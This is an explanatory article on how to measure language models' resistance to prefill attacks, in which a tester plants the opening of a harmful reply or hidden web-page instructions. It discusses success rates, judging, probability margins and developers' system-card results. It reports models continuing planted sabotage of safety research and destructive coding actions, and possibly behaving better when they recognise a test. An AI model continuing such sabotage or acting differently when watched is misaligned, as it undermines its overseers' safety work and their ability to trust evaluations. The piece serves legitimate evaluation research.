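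Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows the same pattern for a different attack, which hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Without extra protection, 29.7% of the attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 97% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 55%. A test should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success, since one can't substitute for the other.

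A baseline without planted text needs the same number of attempts as the attack. Suppose a model answers 5% of plain harmful requests, and a planted opening has no effect. In five attempts with the opening, at least one will succeed about 23% of the time. Comparing that rate with the 5% for a single plain request would make the opening look more than four times as effective as asking directly.

Picking the best strategy after seeing the results also inflates its measured success rate. Suppose 23 strategies each work on 20% of requests. On a set of 179 requests, luck typically moves each measured rate by about 3 percentage points, so the best of the 23 might score around 26%. To allow for this, Struppek and colleagues also reported the best group of plain replies. Another solution is to choose the strategy using half of the requests and measure its success on the other half.

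The any-strategy rate is also a worst case because it assumes the attacker can tell which of the 115 replies is useful. That is easy for someone asking how a film ends, but may be hard for someone asking about chemistry they don't understand.

### What the judge reads

A judge should score only what the model added. If a tester plants 100 tokens of a harmful answer and the model refuses immediately, the full reply contains those 100 tokens, and a judge who reads all of it may call the attack a success. Struppek and colleagues removed the planted text before judging, as did Brůna and colleagues. The inpainting scores for whole pictures had the same problem, since the researchers supplied most of each picture.

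However, removing the planted text can hide harm. If the planted text is "The thief turns out to be the" and the model adds "lighthouse keeper", the addition means little by itself. A second judge could read the whole reply, with the planted part marked, and decide whether the model's words completed something harmful.

Some attack strategies scramble the model's reply, which can make a useful answer hard to read. Struppek and colleagues used a simple automatic process to clean up such replies before judging them, so that odd formatting wouldn't count as a failed attack.

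The automatic judge also needs checking, and the size of its disagreements with human scores matters as well as their number. In Brůna and colleagues' study, one author rescored 100 replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on eight. Seven of those disagreements were by one point on a three-point scale, and one was by two.

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all replies belong to one category. Two judges who each label 95% of replies safe at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

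$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement between two judges and is 0 for two random judges and 1 for perfect agreement. When Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of whether a model had overridden planted text, kappa was 0.917. That is very high, but two language models can make the same mistake, so a human check is still worthwhile.

### Immediate, late and absent overrides

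Two testers who agree on every reply can still rank models differently if they count late overrides differently. The figures in this table are invented.

| Outcome over 100 harmful requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate override | 60 | 30 |
| Harmful passage, then a refusal | 5 | 50 |
| No override | 35 | 20 |
| ASR if a late override counts as a failed attack | 35% | 20% |
| ASR if a late override counts as a successful attack | 40% | 70% |

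Model B looks safer if only the ending counts, but Model A looks much safer if the harmful passage counts. The right rule depends on what the attacker can see. A service that withholds each reply until it is complete can discard a harmful passage, so Model B might be the better choice there. Someone running either model at home can read everything, including any harmful reasoning, so Model A would be safer in that case.

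The choice of whether to count partial hits also affects real results. When the planted opening was a general agreement to help, Brůna and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 19% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Under a stricter rule that also counts partial hits, the rate would be 41%. Publishing all three categories lets readers apply the rule they prefer.

The length limit on replies can also change how a result is classified. Struppek and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for harmful requests, and one tailored opening produced many replies that reached the limit. Any refusal that would have come after that point is missed. Similarly, a check of only the next 50 tokens, like the one Lyu and colleagues used for insertions, would miss an override at token 60. It would help to report how many tokens the model added before the override.

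A reply can also be harmful in intent but useless in practice, so it helps to test whether planting damages the model's abilities. In the FAR.AI study, leaving GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning empty and planting an opening in its answer lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by an average of 14.8 points. An opening tailored to the model's own reasoning lowered it by only 4.1 points. The drop also varied with the type of opening. On mathematics, imitating a system notice lowered the score by 17.4 points, and inventing scholarly references lowered it by 37.7. These scores are averages over five versions of each opening, whereas the harm scores count a strategy as successful if any of its five versions worked, so the two measures correspond to slightly different attackers.

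### What to plant

Testing a model with one planted text shows how well it overrides text of only one length. After Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recover from planted openings, 25-token openings succeeded on 3.8% of requests, and 100-token openings succeeded more than five times as often. Length mattered much less for the model trained on plain refusals, so it can matter most for the models that appear best protected.

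The position of the planted text also matters. On the model trained with planted openings, 25 harmful tokens worked nearly five times as often inside a refusal as at the start of the reply. A thorough test would therefore plant text at the start of the reply, in the middle of it, in any reasoning, and in earlier turns. It should also include generic openings as well as ones that name the topic, which usually work better.

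It is harder to test fairly whether it matters who wrote the planted text. A tester who compares a model's own writing with off-policy text biases the comparison if they select the model's own text because it led to bad behaviour, since they have already chosen situations in which that model behaves badly. Anthropic found this problem in earlier tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files. In these tests, several models continued sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, starting from just before the destructive action. Each model was more likely to act destructively when continuing its own sessions.

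For Mythos 5, Anthropic gathered sessions from several Claude versions, measured every model on each version's sessions and averaged the results. Each model could take up to eight further actions, because in preliminary tests fewer than 2% of runs had their first destructive command after the eighth action. Another approach would be to pick sessions at random, regardless of how they ended, but destructive actions are so rare that most sessions would contain nothing to measure.

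### The margin between continuing and refusing

Sampling many replies takes a lot of compute, and it can't distinguish between two models that refused every time, even though one may have been very close to complying. Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can measure how close it is to complying without generating a reply.

The score that Lyu and colleagues used to choose training examples works for this purpose. They call it a *margin*, and its simplest form compares the probability of a harmful continuation $h$ with that of a refusal $r$, given the request and partial reply $\tau$:

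$$\Phi(\tau) = \log p(h \mid \tau) - \log p(r \mid \tau)$$

A positive margin means the model is more likely to continue the planted text than to override it. Suppose a tester plants "In the last scene, the" in a reply from a film club's chatbot that keeps endings secret. If the chatbot gives "detective confesses" a probability of 0.2 and "Sorry, I" a probability of 0.008, the continuation is 25 times as likely, and the margin, which is the natural log of that ratio, is about 3.2. The tester can add or remove planted words to see how the margin changes.

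The simple form can mislead when the two candidates differ in length. Suppose the continuation has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and the refusal has 10 with a probability of 0.2 each. The margin is −6.2, which seems to favour refusing even though each token of the continuation is much more probable. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, as in the training version, changes the margin to about 1.4.

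But dividing a response's log-probability by its length can hide an unlikely first token. A ten-token refusal might have a first token with a probability of 0.001 and nine more with a probability of 0.99 each. The geometric mean probability per token is then about 0.5, although the model has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting the refusal. This is a realistic case because shallow alignment concentrates the decision to refuse in the first few tokens. A tester could report the probability of starting to refuse separately from the length-adjusted margin.

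The margin also covers only the wordings that the tester lists, and a model might override in another way, such as by changing the subject. A margin measured at one point can't reveal an override 200 tokens later. The measure is most useful for comparing versions of the same model and for finding weak points to test with full replies.

### Separating an override from other behaviour

A model that abandons every planted opening would have an attack success rate close to zero but would be useless for finishing a half-written letter. A test therefore also needs sound openings, which the model should continue, to measure false overrides. These should match the harmful openings in length, position and style, or the model could pass by reacting to the form of the text. For example, the film club could plant "In the last scene, the" after a request for a secret ending, where the model should override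 it, and again after a member asks for help finishing a summary of their own short story, where the model should continue it.

A tester can set up a similar pair in mathematics by planting the first half of a correct solution and the first half of a wrong one. A model with good judgment should build on the correct start and abandon the wrong one. The tester cannot tell from the model's score on ordinary problems whether it threw away correct work and started again, so they have to check the continuation as well as the answer.

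Planted text that agrees with the model's usual view is another useful control. If a model normally prefers indie games and the planted text also praises them, a switch to blockbusters can't be a return to its own view. Suppose the model switches away from the planted view in 8% of these cases and in 45% of cases where the text opposes its preference. Some of the 45% may then be ordinary inconsistency. Wang and colleagues used text of both kinds. To check that the text pointed clearly in one direction, they first asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's choice from the planted text alone, and dropped the cases where it couldn't.

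A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Testers should score detection of planted text separately, since Wang and colleagues found that models often detect it without overriding it and override it without detecting it. Testers should also check whether the model realises that the whole situation is artificial. Counting how often it mentions this is not enough, because a model can be capable of recognising a test but rarely say so. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Anthropic includes in its card, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 1.3% of cases when continuing planted misconduct. In a separate test, when AISI gave it pairs of real records and synthetic copies, it identified the real ones with 84% accuracy.

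Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the activity associated with noticing a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Similar changes to Mythos 5 had no dramatic effect. Neither result is specific to planted text, but the method would work well for studying it.

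### What developers report

Some developers now measure responses to planted text before they release a model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 separates *full-turn prefill*, in which the tester writes complete earlier turns in the model's voice, from *partial-turn prefill*, in which the model has to finish an incomplete turn. The card describes partial-turn prefill as more powerful, so a good full-turn score doesn't show that a model would resist it. Newer Claude models no longer accept partial-turn prefill from most outside users.

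Anthropic gets its full-turn score from an automated audit of about 2,900 investigations per model. Another AI model plays the user, working from a largely handwritten list of scenario descriptions, and can plant earlier turns. A judge then scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Claude Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a minor regression on prefills compared with Sonnet 4.6, although most of the model's alignment measures improved.

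These audit scores are useful for comparing Claude models but aren't attack success rates. The judge gives a prefill score only when the investigator has planted something, and the investigator can adapt as the conversation develops, so two models may receive different planted text. An average on a 10-point scale also doesn't show whether a model often misbehaves slightly or occasionally misbehaves badly.

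AISI gave models records in which an AI research agent had already begun to undermine safety research. A pre-release version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When no misconduct was planted, Mythos 5 didn't sabotage the research at all, so a test without planted text would not have shown this difference between the models.

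The increase is also an exception to Wang and colleagues' finding that newer models were generally better at abandoning planted misconduct. A new release can be worse at this than the one before it, even if it does well on most other safety measures.

It is less clear how much the 14% matters outside the test. AISI points out that a deployed model may never encounter such a record. But a model could drift into misconduct after misunderstanding what a user wants, and one that tends to continue its earlier behaviour would then be slower to stop. A misbehaving agent could also pass its record to other agents and lead them to misbehave too. It is not known whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it. Anthropic considers the behaviour neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

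Wang and colleagues recommend that developers report detection and overriding separately, which would make the results of tests like AISI's easier to interpret.

| Part of the test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Attempts per request, sampling settings, and the single-attempt, best-strategy and any-strategy rates |
| Baseline | Results for plain requests with the same number of attempts |
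| Planted text | Its length, position, topic and author, and how the tester selected it |
| Judging | What the judge read, the threshold for success, and agreement with people and other judges |
| Timing | Shares of immediate, late and absent overrides, and the length limit |
| Usefulness | Accuracy on harmless questions with the same kinds of planting |
| False overrides | How often the model abandoned matching openings that it should have continued |
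| Recognition | Detection of planted text and of the test itself, each scored separately from overriding |
| Uncertainty | Number of requests and a range for each rate |
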